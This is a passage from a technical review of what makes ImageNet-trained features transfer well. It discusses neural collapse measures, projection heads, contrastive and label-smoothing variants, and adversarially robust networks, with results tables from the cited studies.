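One candidate is the number of directions in which the features vary. Tight clusters can be spread over hundreds of directions or far fewer. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) varied the temperature of ordinary softmax and measured the numerical rank of the logits, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary noticeably. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a higher temperature lowered the rank from 947 to 128. The paper also fitted linear probes for a different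 dataset at every layer. Accuracy at the last layer was 5% below the best layer at the normal temperature and 22% below it at the higher temperature.

They explain this by what happens at the start of training, when a high temperature makes the class probabilities almost equal for every image. The network then has to produce larger logits before it can reduce the loss much. Logits grow fastest when the strongest direction in each layer lines up with the strongest direction in the next, because the increases then multiply from layer to layer. As a result, a few directions grow quickly and the rest fall behind. The effect depends on the architecture, though. In VGG-19, an older convolutional network, the last-layer features already transferred poorly to other data at the normal temperature, and raising the temperature made little difference.

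This mechanism may not apply directly to cosine softmax, whose logits don't depend on the length of the feature vectors. The number of directions also can't explain every difference among the nine objectives. Softmax and sigmoid spread the variance of their penultimate features over directions in much the same way, yet sigmoid has greater class separation and mostly worse probe results. Still, Masarczyk and colleagues show that temperature can change more than one property of the features, so we can't conclude from the temperature experiment that tight clustering alone causes the damage.

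Data augmentation, by contrast, raises ImageNet accuracy without tightening the clusters. When Kornblith, Chen and colleagues added AutoAugment to four of the objectives, R² changed by less than 0.01 each time. For softmax, it rose from 0.349 to 0.353.

This is possible because R² measures separation by averaging the distances between all the training images, while accuracy depends only on whether each new photograph falls on the right side of a boundary. The softmax network classifies 93.6% of the training images correctly but only 77.0% of the validation images, so accuracy on new photographs could improve a lot without changing the overall spread of the features. Augmentation makes changes in colour or framing less likely to push a new photograph across a boundary. It doesn't change the loss function, so it doesn't change how far apart the logits have to be.

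## Does tight clustering of classes always harm transfer, and can training avoid it?

Clustering is tightest when all training images of a class have identical features. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this limit neural collapse in 2020. They observed networks approaching it when training continued well past the point where the network classified every training image correctly. One group of researchers later used neural collapse to explain why pretrained networks can learn new classes from a handful of images, but another found that networks transfer worse the more they have collapsed.

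### Measuring collapse

In a fully collapsed network, each training image's features equal the average for its class, and the class averages are as far apart as possible. Measured from the overall average, the class averages all have the same length, and the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With three classes, the averages point 120° apart, and with 1,000 they are almost perpendicular.

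Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, give the usual measure of within-class collapse:

NC1 = (1/K) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Σ_W is the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages, and Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the class averages around the overall average. The symbol † denotes the pseudoinverse, which exists even when the ordinary inverse does not. NC1 is roughly the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, averaged over the directions in which the class averages differ. NC1 is zero at complete collapse.

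Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, use a simpler ratio, the variance within classes divided by the variance between class averages. By a similar measure, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with softmax is far from neural collapse, because its features vary almost twice as much within classes as between them. For ImageNet features, the early stages of collapse therefore matter more than full collapse.

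### The case that collapse helps

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure collapse for two classes at a time:

V = (v₁ + v₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two classes, and v₁ and v₂ are the average squared distances of each class's images from that class's average. In the earlier example of two classes centred on 0° and 90°, V is 0.17 when the images lie 30° either side of their class's centre and 0.016 when they lie 10° either side.

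Their argument has three steps. If V is small on the training images, and there are many of them, it will also be small on new images of the same classes. The next step treats each class as if it were a single example. The pretraining classes are then a sample from a larger population of classes, and if V is small for a large enough sample, it should be small for other classes from that population. Finally, if V is small for the new classes, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class average will make few mistakes. With k new classes and n labelled images of each, its expected error is at most

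16 · (k − 1) · V · (1 + 1/n)

For five classes with five images each, the bound is 76.8 · V, which is below 100% only if V is under 0.013. Even the tighter of the two arrangements above has too large a V for that. The general bound is too loose to predict actual error rates, though Galanti and colleagues derive much smaller bounds for normally distributed features.

They pretrained convolutional networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen classes, froze the backbone, and fitted a linear classifier to five new classes. They used several datasets, including Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. With more pretraining classes, V fell and accuracy rose on the new classes. With five labelled images per class, their best version reached 74.7% on Mini-ImageNet, where guessing would give 20%.

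### The case that collapse hurts

Hui and colleagues distinguish collapse on the training images from collapse on new images. They trained several kinds of network on small image datasets until the training loss was almost zero. Within-class variation usually fell close to zero on the training images, but never on the test images. When they increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, variation at the end of training fell on the test images but rose on the training images.

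This does not necessarily contradict the first step in the argument by Galanti and colleagues, because the two groups set different standards. Galanti and colleagues show that V becomes small on new images if there are enough training images. Hui and colleagues say that features collapse on new images only if the variation would disappear entirely with longer training, whatever the size of the training set.

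Complete collapse on new images would in any case be bad for most other tasks. Suppose a network learns to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and objects, and its features collapse to two points. Any classifier that uses these features can give only two answers, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes is at most 20%.

Hui and colleagues tested a milder version of this. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell animals from vehicles, using 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures covering four kinds of each, and saved copies during training. They then fine-tuned each copy on 10,000 other pictures to name all eight classes. The copies with more collapse on the first task reached lower accuracy on the second. The pattern was the same for a small network that first learned to tell odd digits from even ones and then to name all ten digits.

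The copies with more collapse had also trained for longer, so something else that changes during training could have caused the damage. The digit experiment used only 100 test images, too few to measure small differences. But the damage appeared even though Hui and colleagues fine-tuned every layer, which removes most of the differences between ImageNet objectives. They left out linear probes because they did much worse than fine-tuning.

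### How both can be right

The two groups tested very different kinds of transfer.

| | Galanti and colleagues | Hui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining classes | 5 to 60, chosen at random | 2, each a group of smaller classes |
| New task | Five other classes | The smaller classes within each group |
| Backbone | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
| Labelled images for the new task | Usually 5 per class | 500 digits or 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures |
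| Main difference between the networks | Number of pretraining classes | Length of training |

Galanti and colleagues' argument requires many pretraining classes, drawn from the same population as the new ones. Hui and colleagues used two pretraining classes, and their new task consists entirely of distinctions that the first task rewarded the network for ignoring. The two results are therefore compatible.

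The experimental results agree more than the conclusions do. Galanti and colleagues found that V on the pretraining classes tended to be larger when there were more of these classes, because the task was harder. The networks that transferred best were therefore less collapsed on the pretraining classes and more collapsed on the new ones. To avoid overfitting to the pretraining data and classes, they also chose a network from the first 60 passes through the data instead of using the last ten of 100. This improved results. With the same learning-rate schedule, accuracy on Mini-ImageNet rose from 72.4% to 74.7%.

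Li and colleagues measured collapse on both the pretraining and the downstream classes. They pretrained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of augmentation and of adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. Linear probes did better on CIFAR-10 when the CIFAR-10 features had collapsed more. They also did better when the features of the CIFAR-100 training images had collapsed less (higher NC1), but only until NC1 reached about 1.0. In another of their experiments, this second relation still held above 2.0, so there is no single best value of NC1.

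Such a limit has to exist, because within-class variation alone doesn't make features useful. A network with random weights has a lot of variation within each class, but its class averages are so close together that it separates classes poorly. Li and colleagues suggest that NC1 mixes how varied the images of a class are with how well the features tell classes apart.

Transfer from ImageNet falls between the two kinds of test. Telling car models apart requires splitting broad ImageNet classes, as in the test by Hui and colleagues, and tight clusters hurt there. Moderately tight clusters help on pets, where most of the classes are also ImageNet classes.

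Tight clusters in the new task's own training images do not guarantee accuracy either. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on aircraft, the clusters in the training images tightened, with NC1 falling from 19.8 to 0.25, and accuracy rose from the linear probe's 44.8% to 83.5%. On pets, NC1 fell from 1.49 to 0.12, but accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 86.3%. They used the same learning rate for all the datasets, and it may have been too high for pets. Kornblith and colleagues ran a wider search and found that fine-tuning usually helps on that dataset.

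Li and colleagues also tested an alternative that retrains only one block of layers, changing about 7% of the weights in a ResNet-50, and adds that block's output directly to the penultimate features. It reached 92.1% accuracy on pets, better than either the probe or full fine-tuning, but only 72.6% on aircraft.

### Collapse in some directions only

NC1 and V both include variation that may have no effect on a given task. For a linear classifier to tell two classes apart, the classes mostly need to be compact along the line joining their averages, and they can be spread out by any amount at right angles to it.

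Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, measure only the variation along that line. If d is the distance between the averages of classes i and j, u is the direction from one to the other, and Σ_i is the covariance matrix of class i, their measure is

Ṽ_ij = (uᵀ Σ_i u) / d²

They prove that a nearest-class-average classifier that uses the true averages mistakes an image of class i for class j with probability at most 4Ṽ_ij. The constant 4 can't be lowered without further assumptions about the features.

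In an example with two classes and two normally distributed features, the class averages are 4 apart, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the line between them and 2 across it. Then Ṽ is 0.25/16, or about 0.016, and the error is at most 6%, although most of the variation within each class remains. With few labelled images, the variation across the line also matters because it makes the estimates of the averages less accurate. Adding the terms that Luthra and colleagues derive for this gives a bound of about 11% for 100 labelled images per class and 57% for ten, which is above the 50% error of guessing.

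They then trained networks on Mini-ImageNet with four methods that use no labels, including SimCLR. During training, Ṽ fell from about 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.13. The measure that includes all directions fell only modestly, and sometimes rose for a while. So these networks bring the images of a class together along the directions that separate it from other classes, but keep much of the variation in other directions.

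That remaining variation can serve other tasks. Luthra and colleagues prove that if two sets of labels are independent, as colour and shape can be, and Ṽ is small for both, the directions that separate colours must be nearly perpendicular to those that separate shapes. They checked this on artificial pictures that varied in colour, background, shape and size. The directions overlapped considerably before training and were close to perpendicular afterwards.

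This helps explain why clustering can either help or harm transfer. Clusters that are compact only along the lines between classes can preserve other differences within a class, while full neural collapse removes them all. But Luthra and colleagues trained their models only without labels, so their results don't show how much label smoothing or cosine softmax tightens clusters in the directions that a new task needs.

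### Projection heads

One way to keep more variation in the backbone is to add extra layers, called a projection head, between it and the loss during pretraining and discard them afterwards. The loss acts directly on the head's output, so the strongest clustering can happen there rather than in the backbone.

A small experiment by Hui and colleagues fits this idea. They trained a network with three hidden layers on digits, and the last layer collapsed first and most, the middle layer later and less, and the first layer least.

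Li and colleagues tested projection heads by pretraining ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, discarding any head, and fitting linear probes on CIFAR-10. They measured NC1 from the backbone's features on the CIFAR-100 training images. They trained two of the networks with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those of images from different classes.

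| Pretraining loss | Projection head | NC1 | CIFAR-10 probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | None | 0.001 | 54.0 |
| Softmax | None | 0.771 | 71.2 |
| Supervised contrastive | One linear layer | 0.792 | 69.9 |
| Supervised contrastive | Two layers with a nonlinearity | 2.991 | 79.5 |

Replacing the linear head with a two-layer one raised probe accuracy by 9.6 points when the loss was kept the same. The contrastive loss with the linear head did slightly worse than softmax without a head, so the loss alone doesn't explain the good result in the last row. The squared-error network had collapsed almost completely and transferred worst. Squared error also transferred worst in the comparison of nine ImageNet objectives.

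They also varied the head from one to three layers in ResNet-50s, with all three losses. More layers gave higher NC1 and better transfer, but the improvement levelled off at about three layers. Projection heads are therefore useful beyond contrastive learning, where they are standard. In an ordinary classifier, the classification layer sits on top of the projection head during pretraining.

These results all come from images 32 pixels wide and one pair of closely related datasets, and Li and colleagues warn that they may not hold in general. The gain on ImageNet could be much larger or smaller.

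### Mixing two contrastive losses

Supervised contrastive learning can itself cause collapse, because nothing in its loss rewards differences between pictures of the same class. A common remedy is to add a self-supervised loss, which treats only altered copies of the same picture as a match and pushes all other pictures apart, including those of the same class. The combined loss is

L = (1 − s) · L_supervised + s · L_self

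where s is the weight on the self-supervised part. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out what features minimise this loss if they all have length one and there are enough dimensions to arrange them freely.

In that case, the average variance within classes and the variance between class averages add up to 1, so as one increases, the other decreases. At s = 0 each class collapses to a single point, and at s = 1 every picture is equally far from every other, whatever its class.

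Collapse doesn't disappear as soon as s rises above zero. For m classes with n pictures each, the smallest features-apart setting depends on the temperature τ, which controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The classes keep some variation only if

s > (mn − 1 + E) / (mn − n + nE), where E = exp(m / ((m − 1)τ))

In practice each training step uses only one batch, so Lee and colleagues take n to be the number of pictures per class in a batch. With ten classes and a temperature of 0.1, s must exceed about 0.1 if there are ten pictures per class, but only 0.005 if there are 200. The threshold is higher at higher temperatures. For example, it is 0.55 with a temperature of 0.5 and very many pictures per class. The variances they measured in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 agreed well with the theory.

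One experiment tested which setting transfers best by pretraining ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes with a two-layer projection head, removing the head, and fitting linear probes on 11 datasets.

| s | Within-class variance | Average of 11 (%) | Food (%) | Flowers (%) | Pets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.014 | 68.0 | 58.0 | 88.5 | 79.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.2 | 59.3 | 88.5 | 80.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 68.4 | 59.8 | 88.2 | 79.6 |
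| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1 | 60.4 | 89.5 | 80.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.192 | 68.7 | 61.0 | 87.8 | 79.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4 | 62.7 | 89.3 | 78.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.830 | 63.1 | 62.0 | 85.7 | 67.6 |

A moderate amount of variation gives the best average, but all settings from s = 0 to s = 0.8 lie within 1.1 points of each other, and their order on individual datasets is inconsistent. The only large drop comes from ignoring the labels altogether. Variation helps more on food than on pets.

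The table reports within-class variance at the output of the projection head. At s = 0 that output had almost collapsed, yet the backbone still gave 68.0%. The head may have protected the backbone from collapse, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but this is a guess without measurements of the backbone's own features.

The best amount of variation also depends on the task, so a target value found on one pair of datasets may be wrong for another. When Lee and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, accuracy was highest with a variance of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, well above the 0.133 that worked best for the 100 ImageNet classes.

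### Splitting label smoothing in two

*MaxSup* takes a different approach and changes only the regulariser. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, start by rewriting the label-smoothing loss as the ordinary softmax loss plus an extra term:

α · (z_correct − z̄)

Here α is the smoothing strength, z_correct is the logit of the correct class, and z̄ is the average of all K logits. They split the term according to whether the other logits are lower or higher than the correct one:

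(α/K) · Σ_lower (z_correct − z_k) + (α/K) · Σ_higher (z_correct − z_k)

The first sum penalises the network for raising the correct logit far above the others, as intended. The second sum is empty when the network's answer is right. When the answer is wrong, the second sum is negative, and it lowers the loss further as the wrong logits rise above the correct one. Zhou and colleagues call this error amplification.

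Suppose there are four classes, and the logits are 2 for the correct class and 5, 0 and 1 for the others. The network's answer is wrong because an incorrect class has the highest logit, 5. The first sum gives α · (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75α, and the second gives α · (2 − 5)/4 = −0.75α, so they cancel. The original formula also gives zero, since the average logit is 2, the same as the correct class's logit.

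The term still affects training when its value is zero, because training depends on how the loss changes. Lowering the correct logit or raising any wrong one would reduce the term. Label smoothing therefore pushes the correct logit of 2 down and the wrong logit of 5 up, which is the opposite of what would correct the prediction for this image.

MaxSup penalises the highest logit instead of the correct one:

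α · (z_highest − z̄)

In the example this is α · (5 − 2) = 3α, and minimising it pushes the 5 down and the other three logits up. If the network's answer is right, the highest logit belongs to the correct class, so MaxSup is identical to label smoothing.

The term "error amplification" overstates the effect, because the ordinary softmax loss acts on the same logits much more strongly. If training could adjust the logits directly, label smoothing and MaxSup would both still correct the mistake with α = 0.1. Label smoothing would close the gap between 5 and 2 about 5% more slowly than softmax alone, and MaxSup about 5% faster.

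Even so, the two parts of the label smoothing term affect ImageNet accuracy differently. Zhou and colleagues trained DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, with each part separately. Accuracy was 74.2% without label smoothing, 75.9% with it, 76.0% with only the first part, and 73.6% with only the second. MaxSup reached 76.1%.

For ResNet-50, they also measured the features on the training images and fitted linear probes on CIFAR-10. The table gives average cosine distances, and R² is the class separation index.

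| Method | ImageNet (%) | Distance within classes | Distance overall | R² | CIFAR-10 probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.4 | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.403 | 81.4 |
| Label smoothing | 76.9 | 0.263 | 0.486 | 0.469 | 74.6 |
| Logit penalty | 76.7 | 0.284 | 0.800 | 0.645 | 72.4 |
| MaxSup | 77.7 | 0.293 | 0.608 | 0.519 | 81.0 |

MaxSup has the highest ImageNet accuracy and almost matches softmax on CIFAR-10. Neither measure of clustering ranks the four methods correctly by transfer. MaxSup separates the classes more than label smoothing does, yet its probe scores 6.4 points higher. Distance within classes ranks that pair correctly, but it ranks the logit penalty above label smoothing, which transfers better.

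The overall distances suggest why R² fails to predict transfer here. R² can rise because images of the same class move closer together or because the classes move further apart. Label smoothing shrinks the distance within classes by 15% compared with softmax. MaxSup shrinks it by only 6%, and its higher R² comes mostly from spreading the classes out. But the logit penalty spreads the classes out even more and still harms transfer, so this difference can't fully explain the results.

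The CIFAR-10 results also exaggerate the differences. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues repeated the probes with a wider range of weight penalties and added five more datasets. Probes need larger weights when the clusters are tighter, so a narrow range of penalties can put tightly clustered features at a disadvantage. The table includes online label smoothing, a variant that adjusts the targets to the network's own predictions during training.

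| Dataset | Softmax (%) | Label smoothing (%) | Online label smoothing (%) | MaxSup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 73.1 | 73.9 |
| Birds (200 species) | 70.2 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 67.3 |
| Flowers | 91.0 | 84.8 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| Food | 72.4 | 67.8 | 69.3 | 70.9 |
| Pets | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between softmax and label smoothing shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.6. MaxSup beats label smoothing on all six datasets but trails softmax on every one except pets. On average, label smoothing scores 3.8 points below softmax and MaxSup scores 1.3 below, so MaxSup avoids nearly two-thirds of the loss. Someone who needs both a good ImageNet classifier and reusable features would do better with MaxSup than with label smoothing. For frozen features alone, softmax is the better choice on most of these datasets.

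## When does an inductive bias help transfer, and when does it hurt?

Label smoothing and similar regularisers raise ImageNet accuracy but usually make frozen features worse. Adversarial training, which trains a network to classify images correctly even after small changes chosen to do the most damage, can do the opposite. At a strong setting, it lowers ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by about 13 points but makes the network's frozen features much better for some new tasks and much worse for others.

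### Training on the worst nearby image

Small changes to a picture, often too faint to see, can make an ordinary network mislabel it. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a pig that an Inception v3 network labels "airliner" after such a change.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L(x, y; θ) over images x with labels y. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each image:

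min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is the change to the picture, and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all pixels and colours. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a limit of ε = 3 is enough to turn three pixels from black to white. If the change is spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value can change by about two brightness levels out of 255.

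Each training step has two parts. The first searches for a damaging δ by moving the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, while staying within ε. The second updates the weights using the altered image in place of the original. Salman and colleagues used three search moves per image, so training takes about four times as much computation.

A linear classifier shows why adversarial training favours some features over others. If the classifier's score is w · x + b, a change of length ε to the image can move the score by at most ε‖w‖. Adversarial training therefore subtracts ε‖w‖ from every image's margin, so the classifier does best with cues that are large compared with ε. Suppose the images in two classes differ by a distance of 20 in overall shape and 0.5 in a faint texture. With ε = 1, an attacker can erase the texture difference but not the shape difference. Ordinary training would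 use both cues, but adversarial training discourages the network from relying on the texture, even though it helps identify the class. This is one reason ImageNet accuracy falls.

### Robust networks on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues trained four architectures on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. For each architecture, they trained a standard network and nine robust (adversarially trained) ones, with values of ε from 0.01 to 5. They tested the networks on Caltech-256, another set of object photographs, and on 11 of the 12 datasets that Kornblith and colleagues used. The table gives the accuracy of the best standard network and the best robust one on each dataset.

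| Dataset | Standard, frozen (%) | Robust, frozen (%) | Standard, fine-tuned (%) | Robust, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Birds | 48.4 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Caltech-101 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 51.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
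| Textures | 70.3 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Scenes | 56.0 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

With frozen features, the robust network is ahead on all 12 datasets. Fine-tuning shrinks most of the gaps, as it does with other pretraining differences, but the robust network stays significantly ahead on eight. It also gives better starting weights for object detection.

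Outside the two CIFAR sets, much of the frozen-feature gain comes from one architecture, the version of ResNet-50 that is four times as wide. For ResNet-50 itself, the best robust version beats the standard one by less than a point on five datasets, and on flowers it is no better. The wide network's larger gains already appear at ε = 0.01. That limit allows a change of less than three brightness levels in one colour of one pixel, so it can hardly restrict which features the network uses. Yet frozen accuracy rises from 35.7% to 43.8% on aircraft and from 45.5% to 50.7% on birds, while ImageNet accuracy changes by 0.1 points. The same ε does little for the two narrower versions of ResNet-50. Perhaps the standard wide network learned unusually poor features.

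The frozen baselines are also low. ResNet-50 reaches 44.5% on cars here but 59.5% in the comparison by Kornblith and colleagues, who tuned the penalty on the probe's weights much more thoroughly. The best robust network beats the best of their 16 ordinary networks only on the two CIFAR sets. So the evidence that robustness helps is strong for CIFAR but much weaker for full-size photographs.

### ImageNet accuracy at a fixed level of robustness

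ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to transfer among networks that differ in robustness. Salman and colleagues tested whether the usual relation still holds when robustness stays the same by training six more architectures, from MNASNet to DenseNet-161, all with ε = 3. Their ImageNet accuracies ranged from 41.0% to 66.1%, and their fine-tuned accuracies on CIFAR-10 from 96.0% to 98.7%. The squared correlation between the two was 0.97, compared with 0.79 for standard versions of the same architectures.

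The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy isn't always stronger among robust networks. On pets, the squared correlation was 0.72 for robust networks and 0.87 for standard ones. On cars, it was 0.79 for robust networks and 0.91 for standard ones. Still, a better architecture generally improved transfer in both groups, which supports the view that accuracy and robustness affect transfer separately.

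The effect of robustness depends on the dataset. Adversarial training improved all six architectures on CIFAR-10 and made all six worse on pets. DenseNet-161, for example, rose from 97.8% to 98.7% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 94.6% to 91.9% on pets. Adding a fixed bonus for robustness to ImageNet accuracy would therefore mispredict transfer on one of these datasets.

### When the network ignores the signal

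Salman and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary dataset. Every picture is black except for the top left pixel, which is 0 in one class and δ in the other. However small δ is, the classes are perfectly separable, so they expect a standard network to transfer easily. A robust network has learned to ignore changes smaller than ε. If δ is 0.5, a network trained with ε = 0.1 can still separate the classes, but one trained with ε = 3 treats the two pictures as the same.

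No classifier can then recover the difference, so if the two classes were equally common, accuracy could not exceed 50%, however many examples the classifier had. Real training doesn't produce perfect invariance, so small differences remain. But a linear probe with a penalty on large weights uses them poorly, as it does when classes are tightly clustered.

The size of the useful signal depends on resolution. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so they are enlarged for networks trained on ImageNet. If each pixel becomes a 7-by-7 block, any difference between two pictures appears 49 times, and the distance between them grows by a factor of √49, or 7. A change of length ε is then small compared with the differences between classes. In a full-size photograph of a bird, by contrast, the marking that identifies the species may cover only a few pixels.

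ResNet-50's frozen features fit this account. For the test in the last column, Salman and colleagues shrank the pets pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged them.

| ε | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Aircraft (%) | Birds (%) | Pets (%) | Pets, shrunk first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8 | 79.6 | 37.3 | 48.4 | 90.9 | 54.0 |
| 0.1 | 74.8 | 85.4 | 38.8 | 49.2 | 91.1 | 59.6 |
| 0.5 | 73.2 | 91.1 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 89.6 | 69.3 |
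| 1 | 70.4 | 92.9 | 41.8 | 45.4 | 87.8 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 94.8 | 39.3 | 37.1 | 82.5 | 69.4 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 94.2 | 37.7 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 64.4 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is highest at ε = 3. For most of the other datasets, the best value is at least ten times smaller, though aircraft is an exception for this architecture. On birds, ε = 3 lowers accuracy by more than 11 points.

Shrinking the images raises the best ε on pets from 0.03 (91.3% accuracy) to 1, and puts ResNet-50's best ε between 1 and 5 on all 12 datasets. With the fine detail gone, ignoring it does a robust network little harm, while a standard network has lost cues it relied on. Shrinking is only a diagnostic, since accuracy on pets drops by about 20 points even at the best setting. Resolution is also a rough proxy for how fine the useful differences are, and Salman and colleagues do not consider the test conclusive.

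### Replications and disagreements

Working at the same time, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020). They retrained the last few blocks of standard and robust ResNet-50s on six datasets, including the two CIFAR sets, house numbers and handwritten characters, using 100 to 25,600 training images. The robust network did better on all six, and its lead was largest when there were few training images.

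All six datasets have low-resolution pictures, for which the explanation based on fine detail predicts a gain. Utrera and colleagues also tried Caltech-101 reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, where the robust network scored 83.7% and the standard one 79.1%. They suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. That shift can't be all that matters, though, because Salman and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in different artistic styles, which makes texture useless as a cue, and these transferred less well than the robust networks on every dataset they compared.

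Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, even for CIFAR, in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2019). They fitted a new last layer to frozen ResNet-50 features. The standard network got 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and 72.8% on CIFAR-100, while the robust one got 88.3% and 68.9%. Shafahi and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value separately rather than limiting the total distance, and Utrera and colleagues point to this difference. But Salman and colleagues also tried a per-pixel limit, and it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 78.2% to more than 93%.

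The standard baselines differ between studies much more than the robust results do. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues got 92.4% on CIFAR-10 from an ordinary ResNet-50, close to the figure from Shafahi and colleagues and far above the 79.6% in the table. Against 92.4%, the robust network's 94.8% is a gain of about two points instead of 15. Some of the difference may come from how each group trained the last layer. Salman and colleagues also let the batch-normalisation means and standard deviations adapt to the new pictures, so their backbones were not completely frozen. Their fine-tuning results are more reliable evidence that robustness helps on CIFAR. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024), a later theoretical paper, again reports slightly lower ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial pretraining and training of the last layer, but much better resistance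 to attacks.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, question whether robustness causes better transfer, arguing that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. If all real photographs lie on a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values, and attacks move a picture off it, two networks could agree on every real photograph but behave differently away from the surface. They would then transfer equally well but differ in robustness.

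They propose that regularisation of the backbone matters instead, and that adversarial training helps because it regularises. In their theory, restricting the set of functions the backbone can learn lowers the upper bound on how much the loss on the new task can exceed the loss on the original one. In experiments with ResNet-18, several changes improved transfer by their measure but reduced robustness. One was blurring the ImageNet pictures during training, which helped on CIFAR-10. This fits the idea that low-resolution tasks benefit from a network that ignores fine detail, whether or not it resists attacks.

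Their measure needs care, however. It is

(new task − ImageNet) − (the same difference for a standard network)

where each term is an accuracy. A network can therefore score well by getting worse on ImageNet. In the results from Salman and colleagues, ResNet-50 with ε = 3 loses 8.4 points on pets and 13.0 on ImageNet, which gives it a score of +4.6 even though its features are worse for pets. The counterexamples from Xu and colleagues show that robustness and this relative measure can move in opposite directions. They are much weaker evidence about accuracy on the new task, which is what someone choosing a backbone cares about. Xu and colleagues do report that simple regularisation sometimes beats adversarial training on that too.

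### Width, depth and convolution

The biases built into an architecture are harder to isolate. Azizpour and colleagues found that extra depth improved transfer and extra width hurt it. Salman and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in standard networks but not in robust ones. When they made a standard ResNet-50 two and then four times as wide, its CIFAR-100 accuracy with frozen features went from 57.9% to 60.1% and then to 57.7%. For the robust version (ε = 3), accuracy rose from 79.4% to 80.6% and then to 81.1%.

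The decline at the greatest width depends on the same standard network whose features improved suddenly at ε = 0.01. At that setting, the widest network reaches 72.9% on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 reaches 60.1%, so width clearly helps there. It seems premature to conclude that width is bad for standard networks.

Convolution has an inductive bias towards tolerating shifts in an object's position. It applies the same small filters across the whole image, so moving an object mostly moves its pattern in the feature maps, and global average pooling then discards most of the information about where it was. A vision transformer can compare distant patches from the first layer, and has to learn more of its tolerance to shifts from the training images.

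In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a vision transformer. Both had just under 90 million weights and scored 85.5% on ImageNet. Linear probes on 19 varied datasets averaged 71.0% for ConvNeXt and 67.8% for the transformer. ConvNeXt also lost less ImageNet accuracy when the images were shifted or rescaled.

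The convolutional network's better transfer may come more from its training recipe than from convolution, since the two networks were trained with different recipes. Vishniakov and colleagues also compared versions of both architectures trained on the same 400 million web pictures to match each picture with its caption, and both versions averaged 72.2%.

ConvNeXt's largest lead, 50.0% to 45.4%, was on the group of tasks that includes counting objects and judging their position or orientation. If tolerance to shifts had removed information about position, ConvNeXt should have done worst on these tasks, so the pattern across tasks doesn't fit a simple explanation based on shifts either.

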